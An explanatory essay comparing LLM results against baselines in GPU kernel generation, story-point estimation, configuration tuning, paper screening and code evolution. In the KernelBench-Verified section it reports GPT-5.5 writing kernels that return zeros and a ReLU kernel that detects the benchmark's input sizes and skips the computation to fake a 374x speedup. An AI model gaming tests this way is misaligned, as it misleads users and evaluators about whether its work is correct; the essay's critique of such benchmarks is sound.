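No PyTorch configuration is always the strongest baseline. Ouyang and colleagues found that torch.compile adds a small delay to each run, which matters when the task is tiny. DeepSeek R1's kernels beat eager mode on 12% of Level 1 problems but beat torch.compile on 38%, so eager mode was the harder baseline there. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later made the problems much larger. The ReLU problem's runtime, for example, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

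### From 1.43x to 0.88x

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and added hidden tests. It gave seven LLMs one prompt per problem, and they could not run their code or see error messages. Each LLM made five independent attempts, and the fastest correct one counted. All the programs ran on an H200 GPU.

Zhang and colleagues dropped three of the 250 problems because their correct answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 had written kernels that simply returned zeros, giving speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x.

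| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels | Problems where it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90x | 0.85x | 0.92x | 0.88x | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84x | 0.73x | 0.86x | 0.80x | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58x | 0.57x | 0.77x | 0.61x | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53x | 0.62x | 0.63x | 0.60x | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46x | 0.60x | 0.80x | 0.57x | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28x | 0.65x | 0.76x | 0.48x | 42.9% |
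| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32x | 0.62x | 0.59x | 0.47x | 40.9% |

The speedups are geometric means over the problems each LLM solved correctly. No LLM reached 1x at any level. With the original baseline and tests, GPT-5.5 had averaged 1.43x.

On Level 2, TF32 caused nearly all of the fall. It took GPT-5.5 from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests then took it to 0.85x. The first step splits in the same way as earlier gains:

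1.67 ≈ 0.88 × 1.90

The one-line setting made PyTorch 1.9 times as fast on these problems, a larger gain than GPT-5.5 had appeared to achieve.

TF32 matters less on Level 1 because many of the problems involve no matrix multiplication. GPT-5.5's speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.37x to 1.17x with the hidden tests, and then to 0.90x with TF32 enabled in PyTorch.

The hidden tests repeat each problem with the input numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most errors, because KernelBench's standard inputs all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU program that returned its input as is when the dimensions matched the benchmark's, and ran a real kernel otherwise. This gave a speedup of 374x on the benchmark. A single 374x speedup raises a geometric mean over about 100 problems by about 6%.

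Other failures were ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which worked on the standard inputs but gave large errors when the inputs were bigger or smaller.

Some incorrect programs passed the hidden tests too. Zhang and colleagues had two LLMs review the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch, then checked the six that both flagged by hand and found that four were faulty. One, written by Kimi K2.6, paired each number with the wrong entry in a list, but the answer barely changed because the task was to average about a billion random results.

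### The stronger baseline may be unfair to the LLMs

Zhang and colleagues appear to have turned on TF32 for the baseline but not for the LLMs' programs. If a program leaves a matrix multiplication to PyTorch without turning on TF32 itself, that multiplication runs more slowly than the baseline's. In a real project, turning on TF32 would speed up both multiplications.

One Level 2 problem, a matrix multiplication followed by four simpler steps, looks like an example of this. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the other steps into one kernel, but the result ran at only 0.21x the baseline's speed. By the paper's estimates, the baseline takes about 0.95 milliseconds, of which the multiplication takes 0.8, so GPT-5.5's program must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to an inefficient fused kernel, but if the multiplication was equally fast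 in both programs, that kernel would have to be about 25 times slower than the separate steps it replaced. It is more likely that GPT-5.5's program ran the multiplication without TF32.

The paper acknowledges that its baseline penalises programs that hand work to cuBLAS, and describes this penalty as realistic. It is reasonable to penalise an LLM for forgetting a setting that any expert would use. But the fix is one line, so 0.88x probably understates what a competent programmer could get from GPT-5.5's kernels.

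They also ran the benchmark in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90x on Level 1, 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3, and its speedup on the problem above rose from 0.21x to 1.70x. Zhang and colleagues explain that multiplication takes less time in BF16, so the time saved by fusion is a larger share of the total. Both this and the removal of the TF32 mismatch may have contributed. The BF16 programs were correct less often, on 84.5% of Level 2 problems compared with 99% before.

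The 1.63x speedup is the study's best evidence that an LLM can beat properly configured PyTorch in eager mode. It doesn't show that the LLM can beat torch.compile, which Zhang and colleagues left out because it fails on some code and because they wanted to correct the existing benchmark rather than replace it. They expect torch.compile would have been a harder baseline on Levels 2 and 3.

### Winning most problems but losing on average

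With TF32 on for the baseline, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 64.9% of Level 2 problems, yet its average there was 0.85x. This can happen if the losses are larger than the wins. Suppose an LLM writes three programs with speedups of 1.3x, 1.3x and 0.36x. Two of the three are faster than PyTorch, but the geometric mean is

(1.3 × 1.3 × 0.36)^(1/3) ≈ 0.85

Zhang and colleagues write that most generated kernels are modestly slower than PyTorch. That is true for five of the seven LLMs, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced faster kernels than PyTorch on slightly more than half of all problems. Their average speedups are below 1x because of large slowdowns on the rest.

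A programmer can avoid those losses by timing both versions, which takes seconds, and keeping the faster one. In the example, the third speedup would become 1x and the average would rise to 1.19x. The average of 0.85x applies to a programmer who uses every correct kernel without checking its speed.

Keeping the faster version requires checking that the new kernel is correct on realistic inputs, and the ReLU example shows that a very large speedup is a reason to check more carefully. Memory can also be a problem, since 28% of GPT-5.5's correct programs used more peak GPU memory than PyTorch.

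### Gains over torch.compile

The torch.compile results in *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show how much of a Level 2 gain a standard compiler can already deliver. The paper's 14-billion-parameter model, Dr. Kernel-14B, learned to write kernels by trial and error. Each LLM had up to three turns and received test results and timings after each one. The table shows the share of Level 2 attempts that produced a correct and faster program.

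| | Faster than eager mode | At least 1.2x eager mode | Faster than torch.compile | At least 1.2x torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 3.0% |

About a quarter of the attempts were at least 20% faster than eager mode, but only 2 to 4% were that much faster than torch.compile. The paper's abstract gives only the eager-mode results.

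Part of the problem was what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation, where the LLM replaces a trivial step and leaves the slow ones to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time. Such a program might be slightly faster than eager mode but is unlikely to beat a compiler that fuses the whole chain of operations.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and newer LLMs would probably do better. But for an ordinary chain of operations, it makes sense to try torch.compile before asking an LLM for a kernel.

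In *The FM Agent*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) report much larger speedups over torch.compile, from 2.08x to 20.77x. Their tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write kernels for a selection of Level 3 problems and improved them through an evolutionary search. They timed each kernel more carefully than KernelBench does and allowed much smaller errors.

FM Agent's results matched PyTorch's to within 0.00001, which suggests that the PyTorch baseline ran without TF32. TF32 can change a single number by about 0.05%, so such a close match would be unlikely if only one side had used it. The comparison is fair for users who need full precision, but others could turn on TF32 and might get much of the same speedup from PyTorch alone on problems with large matrix multiplications.

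The FM Agent paper describes no tests with altered inputs like those in *KernelBench-Verified*. A search that keeps whatever runs fastest will also keep a shortcut that happens to pass the tests, so that check matters more for the 20x result than for the 2x one. FM Agent may well have found real improvements, but its results cover selected problems and can't be compared directly with an average over all of KernelBench.

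### Agents against expert code

The LLMs in *KernelBench-Verified* had to write each kernel without running it, which no human expert would do. In the original KernelBench study, letting the LLM revise its code after seeing errors and timings raised the share of Level 2 problems on which it beat eager mode from 36% to 72%. By late 2026, researchers were giving agents hours or days per kernel and comparing the results with the fastest expert-written code.

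The choice of baseline can have an enormous effect here. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, describe their entry in a contest to speed up five operations used in large language models. The organisers supplied a baseline kernel for each from FlashInfer, an open-source library. One of the entry's kernels was 7,970 times as fast as a simple PyTorch version but only 1.12 times as fast as FlashInfer's:

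7,970 ≈ 1.12 × 7,121

The simple version exists to define the right answer, and nobody would use it to run a real model.

On the other four operations, the entry beat the supplied baselines by 1.62x to 29.68x. People had given the agents reference code and steered them when they got stuck. When Shui and colleagues let an agent work alone, its kernels were slower than the steered ones on all five operations and slower than FlashInfer's on two, at 0.27x and 0.83x of FlashInfer's speed.

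Weak baselines probably inflated the larger contest gains. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *JustGoal*, later compared agent-written kernels with the fastest correct version in two open-source libraries. On the operation where Shui and colleagues had reported a 29.68x speedup, the best kernel from any specialised agent, including contest entries, was only 1.72 times as fast as the fastest library version. The two studies used different input sizes, but this seems unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference.

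Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that worked alone. They gave Claude Code, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1, a short prompt asking for a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, and told it not to look at the existing code. It had no special tools or optimisation advice, only a tip on checking correctness. Its kernels were 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as the libraries on eight of ten operations, about as fast on one (0.99x), and clearly slower on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4 (0.77x).

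These results are much stronger than a win over eager mode because the baseline is code that experts wrote for the same hardware. However, the agent had an advantage, since it wrote a separate kernel for each input size, while a library has to handle many sizes. A company that always runs the same sizes could use such kernels directly, but a chatbot would need more general ones because its conversations vary in length.

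### FlashAttention and cuDNN

FlashAttention is probably the hardest of these targets. It computes attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others, and experts have rewritten it for each new generation of NVIDIA GPUs. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent, KernelSeek, that wrote its own versions for two generations, Hopper and Blackwell. A person steered it with short messages, many of them questions about what to measure next, but wrote none of the code.

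The team tested a wide range of scenarios, with different input sizes, number formats and features. In each scenario, they compared KernelSeek's kernels first with FlashAttention, then with the faster of FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and finally with the fastest of FlashAttention, FlashInfer and NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

| | FlashAttention | FlashAttention or FlashInfer | FlashAttention, FlashInfer or cuDNN |
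|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, average speedup | 1.16x | 1.16x | 1.10x |
| Hopper, at least as fast | 135 of 182 | 135 of 182 | 121 of 182 |
| Blackwell, average speedup | 1.46x | 1.39x | 1.07x |
| Blackwell, at least as fast | 98 of 124 | 94 of 124 | 63 of 124 |

On Blackwell, the gain falls from 46% to 7% with the strongest baseline:

1.46 ≈ 1.07 × 1.36

Switching from FlashAttention-4 to the best existing kernel for each scenario would therefore have given most of the apparent gain. The paper reports all of these comparisons, but its abstract gives only the first column.

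Even the 7% lead depends on the mix of scenarios. KernelSeek did best on very short tasks, where part of its lead came from FlashAttention's slower start-up rather than from the kernel itself. On eight scenarios taken from real use, its lead over the best alternative was 2%. But an average lead of any size over the best of three expert libraries is impressive, and a user could use KernelSeek's kernel alongside those libraries, choosing it only where it is fastest.

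*JustGoal* did not include cuDNN among its baselines, although cuDNN was the fastest existing option in 92 of KernelSeek's 124 Blackwell scenarios. The 1.14x speedup that *JustGoal*'s agent achieved on the backward pass of FlashAttention-4, which is used in training, might shrink or disappear against cuDNN. Its gains on newer operations would probably shrink less, because NVIDIA has had less time to write good kernels for them.

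Human guidance still seemed to matter. Before building KernelSeek, the team had tried an agent that worked alone with a large set of tools and reference documents. It stopped improving at half of FlashAttention-3's speed on 26 test cases, while KernelSeek reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same cases. Each system was run only once, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related task. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), design advice from experts raised the average performance score of five LLMs from 1.46 to 1.95.

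### From a faster kernel to a faster model

A company that runs a neural network cares about the speed of the whole network, and a single kernel may account for only a small part of the running time. If an operation takes 20% of that time and a new kernel makes it five times as fast, the total running time falls by 16%, a speedup of 1.19x.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLM-based tools on writing replacements for the kernels that companies use to run models in production. The new kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the originals when tested separately, but the best overall speedup was 1.25x when they were put into 11 complete models.

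Only 20% of the sets of winning kernels ran correctly without changes. Some kernels worked alongside the original parts but failed alongside the tool's own replacements. Testing kernels separately also gave a misleading ranking of the tools. Claude Code matched or beat KDA, a specialised kernel-writing agent, at every level of the separate tests, but inside complete models KDA's overall score, which combines speed with correctness, was three times Claude Code's.

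## Effort estimation, tuning and classification compared with small models

When an LLM estimates how much work a programming job will take, chooses a program's settings, or sorts documents into categories, the natural baseline is a small model that a laptop can train in minutes. The classifiers built on code metrics that matched language models at finding vulnerabilities are models of this kind. For GPU kernels, by contrast, the natural baseline is code that experts have improved for years.

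In the Communications of the ACM opinion piece where he makes the 5% claim about LLM papers, Tim Menzies also argues for small models in effort estimation and tuning. The effort estimation study he cites doesn't support his description of it. In a later paper he co-wrote, an LLM did slightly better than small models at tuning. In document classification, the best LLMs scored slightly higher than the best classical classifiers, but the uncertainty in the scores could explain the difference.

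### Story points and the median

Many software teams measure effort in story points. A small fix might get 1 point and a large new feature 8. An estimation tool predicts a task's points from its title and description.

Menzies writes that researchers at University College London found that an SVM was more accurate than "Big AI" at this and ran 100 times faster. The SVM's inputs were TF-IDF scores, which count how often each word appears in a text and give less weight to words that appear in many texts. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) repeats the claim.

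In the cited study, *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) re-test Deep-SE, a neural network from 2019. They describe it as a long short-term memory network, an older design than the transformer, so it isn't an LLM. The original Deep-SE paper, which Menzies co-wrote, reported that the network beat the SVM in every project and had lower errors than two trivial rules, which always predict the mean or the median of a project's past story points.

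Tawosi and colleagues reran Deep-SE on the original 16 projects and then on a new collection of 31,960 tasks from 26 projects. In the new collection, they trained each method on the oldest 60% of a project's tasks, used the middle 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the newest 20%. The error is the average difference between predicted and actual points.

The replication found two mistakes in the original Deep-SE experiment. One affected the trivial rules, whose published scores could be reproduced only by adding one point to every prediction. On the Usergrid project, for example, the original paper gave an error of 1.03 for Deep-SE and 1.60 for always predicting the median. The correct error for the median was also 1.03, so the apparent 36% improvement was due to the mistake.

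The second mistake was that the code capped the largest story-point values in the test data as well as the training data. In one project, this changed 68 test tasks to 21 points each. Capping the test data makes any method look more accurate because it removes the extreme values, which are the hardest to predict. The original team said they had not meant to alter the test data.

Without the cap, the results on the 26 projects were as follows.

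| | Average error (story points) | Projects with a lower error than the median | Same error | Higher error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-SE | 1.78 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Median | 1.85 | | | |
| SVM | 2.07 | 3 | 14 | 9 |

The first column is a simple average of the project scores. Deep-SE's small lead over the median depends on one project, Moodle. Without Moodle, the median leads by 1.67 to 1.71.

The SVM was therefore no more accurate than Deep-SE. In a direct comparison, Deep-SE was significantly better in five projects and significantly worse in four. The study doesn't support the claim about speed either, because it gives running times only for Deep-SE, which took about 12 minutes per project. The "100 times" figure is close to the speed difference in *Easy over Hard*, but that paper studied a different task.

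The SVM may also have been a weak baseline. Its error was identical to the median's in 14 of the 26 projects, which suggests that it predicted the same number of points for nearly every task. The SVM's inventors had not published their code, so Tawosi and colleagues used a version written by Deep-SE's developers. A carefully tuned SVM might have done better.

GPT2SP, a later tool, is closer to an LLM because it uses a transformer. Its developers reported errors 6 to 47% lower than Deep-SE's. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) re-tested it in a second report, also titled *Agile Effort Estimation*, and found a bug in the code that calculated the error. With the bug fixed, GPT2SP beat the median in only 6 of 16 projects, and the difference was significant in only 3. The median had the lowest error of any method in 8 projects. Even so, *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning*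 (2025) still describes GPT2SP as state of the art.

The task descriptions may not contain enough information to estimate effort. Tawosi and colleagues give the example of five closely related tasks from one project, whose story points ranged from 1 to 8. A modern LLM might recognise that updating the documentation takes less work than adding a feature, but neither re-test included one. A study that does should compare its estimates with the median, which takes almost no computation.

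### How BareLogic chooses settings

A large program can have dozens of settings, and trying one combination may mean rebuilding the program and running all its tests. A good tuning method finds a combination that makes the program run fast or use few resources after trying only a few.

Menzies and his collaborators have created a repository called MOOT, which contains problems of this kind collected from published papers. Each problem is a table, and each row contains one combination of settings and its measured results, such as how much data the program handled per second and how long each request took. A row's results stay hidden until the tuning method looks them up, which is called labelling the row. Because the results are already recorded, researchers can repeat an experiment many times without rebuilding anything.

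BareLogic, a program that Menzies wrote for teaching, works as follows:

1. Label four random rows.
2. Score each labelled row by its distance from an ideal result, which combines the best value of every goal, and sort the rows.
3. Put the top √N of the N labelled rows in a "best" group and the others in a "rest" group. With 16 labelled rows, the groups have 4 and 12.
4. Train a Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely a given combination of settings would be in each group.
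5. Find the unlabelled row with the highest value of log(likelihood in best) − log(likelihood in rest).
6. Label that row and return to step 2. When the budget runs out, return the best row found and a small decision tree built from the labelled rows.

Menzies measures success as a percentage of the optimum:

100 × (1 − (*found* − *closest*) / (*average* − *closest*))

All three terms are distances from the ideal result. If the average row is 0.60 away, the closest row in the table is 0.10 away, and BareLogic finds one 0.15 away, the score is 90%. An average row scores 0%.

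Across 63 tasks, BareLogic reached 62% of the optimum with 8 labels, nearly 80% with 16 and close to 90% with 32. Using 64 labels barely improved the result. Menzies ran every task 20 times, and the whole experiment took three minutes on an ordinary laptop.

### Random picks come close

Those scores look less remarkable next to a trivial baseline, which the opinion piece doesn't include. Ganguly and Menzies later ran several methods on 127 MOOT tasks, including one that labels random rows and keeps the best one. Their LITE method works almost the same way as BareLogic, while SMAC, TPE and DEHB are established optimisers. The table shows the average percentage of the optimum that each method reached with each number of labels.

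| | 6 labels | 12 | 24 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITE | 53 | 69 | 77 | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Random rows | 54 | 64 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 87 |
| SMAC | 50 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| TPE | 46 | 63 | 67 | 77 | 81 | 82 |
| DEHB | 42 | 43 | 53 | 59 | 60 | 68 |

Random picking works because only one of the picks has to be good. The probability that at least one of *n* random rows is among the best 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 92% for 50 rows. Many rows are also near-duplicates. Ganguly and Menzies divided a table of 10,000 rows into 4,096 possible groups by similarity and found that only about 100 contained any rows. They advise against simple methods when the rows are more spread out, or when safety depends on the last few per cent.

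With 50 labels, LITE reached 83%, only five points above random picking. Random picking needed 100 labels to reach 83%. Halving the number of labels is a worthwhile gain if each one takes an hour of testing.

The established optimisers did about as well as random picking or worse, and SMAC took more than 100 times as long to run as LITE. But they may have been at a disadvantage, because SMAC, TPE and DEHB normally generate new combinations of settings, while LITE is designed to choose from a fixed list. DEHB also saves time by giving most combinations a short trial first, which doesn't seem possible with a table of finished results.

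Menzies presents BareLogic as an alternative to LLMs, but neither of these experiments included an LLM.

### An LLM on the same tasks

In *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), Lohith Senthilkumar and Menzies had already used an LLM to warm-start a learner like BareLogic. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the names of the settings and a few rows labelled good or bad, and it suggested two better combinations and two worse ones. The learner then started from the real rows most similar to those suggestions.

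The strongest rival was a Gaussian process, which fits many possible curves to the labelled rows. For every other row, it estimates a score μ and an uncertainty σ, then labels the row with the highest value of

μ + κσ

where κ is a constant. It therefore tries rows that look good and rows it knows little about. The LLM did well on tasks with few settings, but the Gaussian process was clearly better on those with more than 11.

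In *From Brittle to Robust*, Senthilkumar and Menzies blame this result on using a single prompt. An LLM's single answer to an unfamiliar problem may be generic or wrong. Their method, SynthCore, opens many separate sessions with the same LLM, shows it different random examples each time and asks for one better combination. It labels the real row nearest to each suggestion and keeps the best row. Unlike a majority vote, this needs only one good suggestion.

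The table shows how often each method ranked first or tied for first. "Exploit" chooses rows by the same rule as BareLogic, so it shows roughly how BareLogic would compare with the LLM.

| | Up to 5 settings | 6 to 11 settings | More than 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier study** | | | |
| LLM, single prompt | 100% | 64% | 53% |
| Gaussian process | 55% | 64% | 100% |
| **New study, 20 labels** | | | |
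| SynthCore | 86% | 85% | 71% |
| Gaussian process | 43% | 77% | 68% |
| Exploit | 71% | 69% | 16% |

A method's rank depends on its competitors, so the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. In the new study, SynthCore did best in all three groups. Senthilkumar and Menzies say this demonstrates the "definitive superiority" of LLMs over the older methods. That is too strong, because SynthCore's lead over its best rival amounts to about two tasks in the group of 12, one task in the group of 14 and half a task in the group of 19.

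A better argument for SynthCore is that it does well on every kind of task. When the groups are weighted by size, it came first or tied on 79% of tasks, compared with 64% for the Gaussian process and 47% for Exploit. But the number of settings is known in advance, so a user could use it to choose between the other two methods. Using Exploit for up to five settings and the Gaussian process for more would give 72%, seven points below SynthCore.

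It is also unclear whether the methods had equal budgets. The paper gives SynthCore's total number of labels as

L + M × (N + 1)

where L is the number of random rows labelled at the start, M the number of sessions and N the number of examples in each. With 20 sessions, one of the two numbers the paper recommends, this comes to more than 40 labels even with one example per session. Yet the reported budget is 20. The sessions may have reused the first rows, which would keep the total down. If they didn't, SynthCore had more than twice its rivals' budget, and extra labels alone could explain its small lead. In the experiment by Ganguly and Menzies, going from 24 labels to 50 raised even random picking by five points.

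The LLM's training data may also have given it an advantage. Knowing what a database setting does is a legitimate advantage, since a user would benefit from it too. But the MOOT tables are public, and a few, such as one on wine quality, come from well-known data sets. Neither paper reports checking whether the LLM had memorised any of the results.

SynthCore and the Gaussian process were both far slower than the simple learners. BareLogic took about a seventh of a second per run on a laptop. Senthilkumar and Menzies received quotes of $5,000 to $20,000 for running the full experiment on a different LLM, DeepSeek-R1. The experiment has 20 runs on each of 49 tasks, so each run would cost about $5 to $20. Still, $20 is little to pay if it saves several hours of testing. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also far behind current LLMs, so a newer one might have a larger lead.

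### Screening papers for a literature review

A systematic review starts with a search that may return hundreds of papers, most of them irrelevant, so someone has to read the abstracts and decide which papers to keep. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) compared 12 LLMs with four classical classifiers on this task, using 518 papers from two completed reviews.

Each LLM rated from 1 to 7 how well a paper met each of two criteria, and a paper stayed in if both ratings were at least 5. The LLMs had no training examples. The classifiers (logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest and naive Bayes) used standard settings and learned from the TF-IDF scores of 50 labelled papers per review.

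| Accuracy | First review (126 papers) | Second review (392 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Best LLMs | 81–82% | 83% |
| Best classical classifiers | About 74% | 80% |
| Excluding every paper | 61% | 68% |

On the second review, the best LLMs had an F1 of 73%, compared with 68% for logistic regression. The 95% confidence intervals of the LLMs and the classical classifiers largely overlapped, and Hida and colleagues concluded that the two approaches performed about equally well.

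The intervals overlap partly because only 76 papers in the first review and 342 in the second were left for testing after training. By a rough calculation, this makes each accuracy score uncertain by about 9 points in the first review and 4 in the second. Two methods can really differ even when their intervals overlap, and a test using only the papers on which they disagreed would be more sensitive. The best LLMs led on both reviews, so they may well be slightly better.

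However, this compares the best of 12 LLMs with the best of four classifiers, which gives the LLMs more chances of a lucky high score. It is also hard to know in advance which LLM to use. Llama 4 Scout was the third most accurate LLM on the first review, but on the second it excluded nearly every paper and had an F1 of 4%. GPT-3.5 classified only 37% of the papers in the second review correctly, far fewer than it would have by excluding them all.

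Hida and colleagues therefore recommend a trial on 50 to 100 papers before relying on an LLM, with logistic regression and the exclude-everything rule as baselines. Such a trial removes much of the LLM's practical advantage, because the labelled papers would be enough to train the logistic regression classifier. More training data or some tuning might make the classifier a stronger baseline. But labelling more papers has little point in a small review, because 50 papers were already 40% of the first one.

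Recall matters more than accuracy when screening papers, since a reviewer can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never see a relevant one that the tool excluded. Hida and colleagues cite a study in which an SVM tuned for recall missed no relevant papers, but people still had to read two thirds of the 551 candidates, and only 10% of those were relevant. In another study, a combination of LLMs reached 99% recall with 27% precision. The two studies used different papers, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

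Hida and colleagues did not compare costs. One pass over the second review takes 784 LLM requests, two per paper, while logistic regression can process the same papers in seconds on a laptop. Labelling 50 papers by hand probably costs more than either. Once trained, though, the classifier gives the same answer every time, whereas many of the LLMs changed some of their decisions between runs, even at temperature zero.

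## Engineered LLM pipelines compared with a plain prompt

When an LLM-based tool beats a search-based tool or a small trained model, the score doesn't show which part of the tool was responsible. Most of these tools are pipelines in which ordinary software selects what goes into each prompt, runs the LLM's answers, returns any errors to the LLM and chooses among several attempts. The LLM might have done just as well with a plain prompt.

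A pipeline therefore needs two baselines. A non-LLM method shows whether using an LLM helps, and a plain prompt to the same LLM shows whether the pipeline helps. Suppose a pipeline scores 60, a plain prompt 55 and the best search-based tool 40:

60 / 40 = (60 / 55) × (55 / 40), or 1.5 ≈ 1.09 × 1.38

Most of the 50% gain comes from the LLM, and the pipeline adds only 9%.

A plain prompt can also be a weaker baseline than a non-LLM tool. LLMSuite, a test generator built on EvoSuite, beat GPT-4o with a plain prompt by a much wider margin than it beat EvoSuite, so comparing it only with the plain prompt would have made it look far more useful than it was.

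More than 40% of the LLM papers at ICSE 2025 lacked a non-LLM baseline, but even a good one isn't enough to judge an engineered pipeline. *LLaMEA* (van Stein and Bäck, 2024) uses an LLM to write optimisation algorithms and improve them over many rounds. Several of the algorithms beat strong traditional optimisers on a standard set of problems, and the baselines included a tuned optimiser. This is good evidence that the algorithms perform well, but it can't show whether the rounds of improvement worked better than requesting many algorithms and keeping the best.

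### Code evolution on a $20 budget

LLaMEA is an example of code evolution, in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites programs and a pipeline scores them and picks which ones to include in the next prompt. The best-known tool of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has improved on several published results in mathematics. AlphaEvolve is not open to outside researchers, so Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested a similar open-source tool, ShinkaEvolve, against two much simpler methods:

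- **Independent sampling** sends the LLM the same prompt over and over and keeps the best program.
- **Sequential sampling** generates a batch of 20 programs, then adds three of them to the prompt for the next batch. It picks the three at random from the programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. After ten batches it starts again.

The test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In one, the program must fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, and all three started from prompts with little mathematical advice.

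| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on 2 of the 9 problems, tied on 2 and lost on 5. Sequential sampling beat it on 4, tied on 2 and lost on 3. This suggests that independent sampling did slightly worse than ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling did about as well. Both were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

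ShinkaEvolve seems to have been tested fairly. Gideoni and colleagues found that it was not competitive at its default settings, so they adjusted the settings, and the ShinkaEvolve paper's first author helped with the runs. NEUZZ's developers did not help with the runs in the re-test they disputed.

The result may not hold for bigger budgets. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both sampling methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had far more money and mathematical advice, so this comparison can't show whether its more complicated search helped.

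Results in other areas were mixed. Both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised tool, in six of ten machine learning competitions, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Both sampling methods needed an extra debugging step in these competitions because first drafts almost never ran.

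### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score, advice to put larger circles in the middle, and the name of a suitable software library. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three runs with a plainer one. Someone comparing ShinkaEvolve using the standard prompt with a rival tool that had no hints would conclude that ShinkaEvolve searched more efficiently, even though part of its advantage came from the prompt.

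Six runs are weak evidence by themselves. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would be among the successes one time in five. But hints also affected the sampling methods, this time for the worse. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the total radius fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent mistakes their tool tended to make.

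How a person sets up the problem can matter even more. On one of the nine problems, all three methods lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large.

### One run per problem

The main weakness of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. On circle packing, that run found the better packing, which only one of its three test runs without hints had done. With a less lucky run there, sequential sampling might have taken a seventh problem, and with luckier ShinkaEvolve runs on other problems, it might have lost some of its six.

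*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three code evolution tools 40 times each on five tasks and found that the number of runs can change how the tools rank. On a task about planning data transfers in the cloud, the tool that ranked last after a single run ranked first when the best of 40 runs counted. The best way to divide a budget between longer runs and more runs also varied by tool and task, so one long run may not have been the best use of ShinkaEvolve's $20.

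On the nine problems, ShinkaEvolve's extra components gave it no large, consistent advantage at this budget. These results can't establish which method is best, but they are enough to require evidence from anyone who claims the more complicated tool is better.

### When the search does help

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) correctly object in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that the two sampling methods do not consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area. But a baseline doesn't have to outperform a pipeline to be useful. If it matches a pipeline with dozens of settings, most of those settings probably aren't needed.

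Beck and colleagues' own method, Hill Sampling, differs from repeated sampling only in that it keeps the best program so far and prompts the LLM to improve it. With the same number of LLM responses, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing and found the best single result on a second problem. On a third there was no significant difference. They tested each problem with a different open LLM and three runs per method, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that building on the best program is worth including. They also tried ways to encourage variety and combine solutions, and found them unnecessary.

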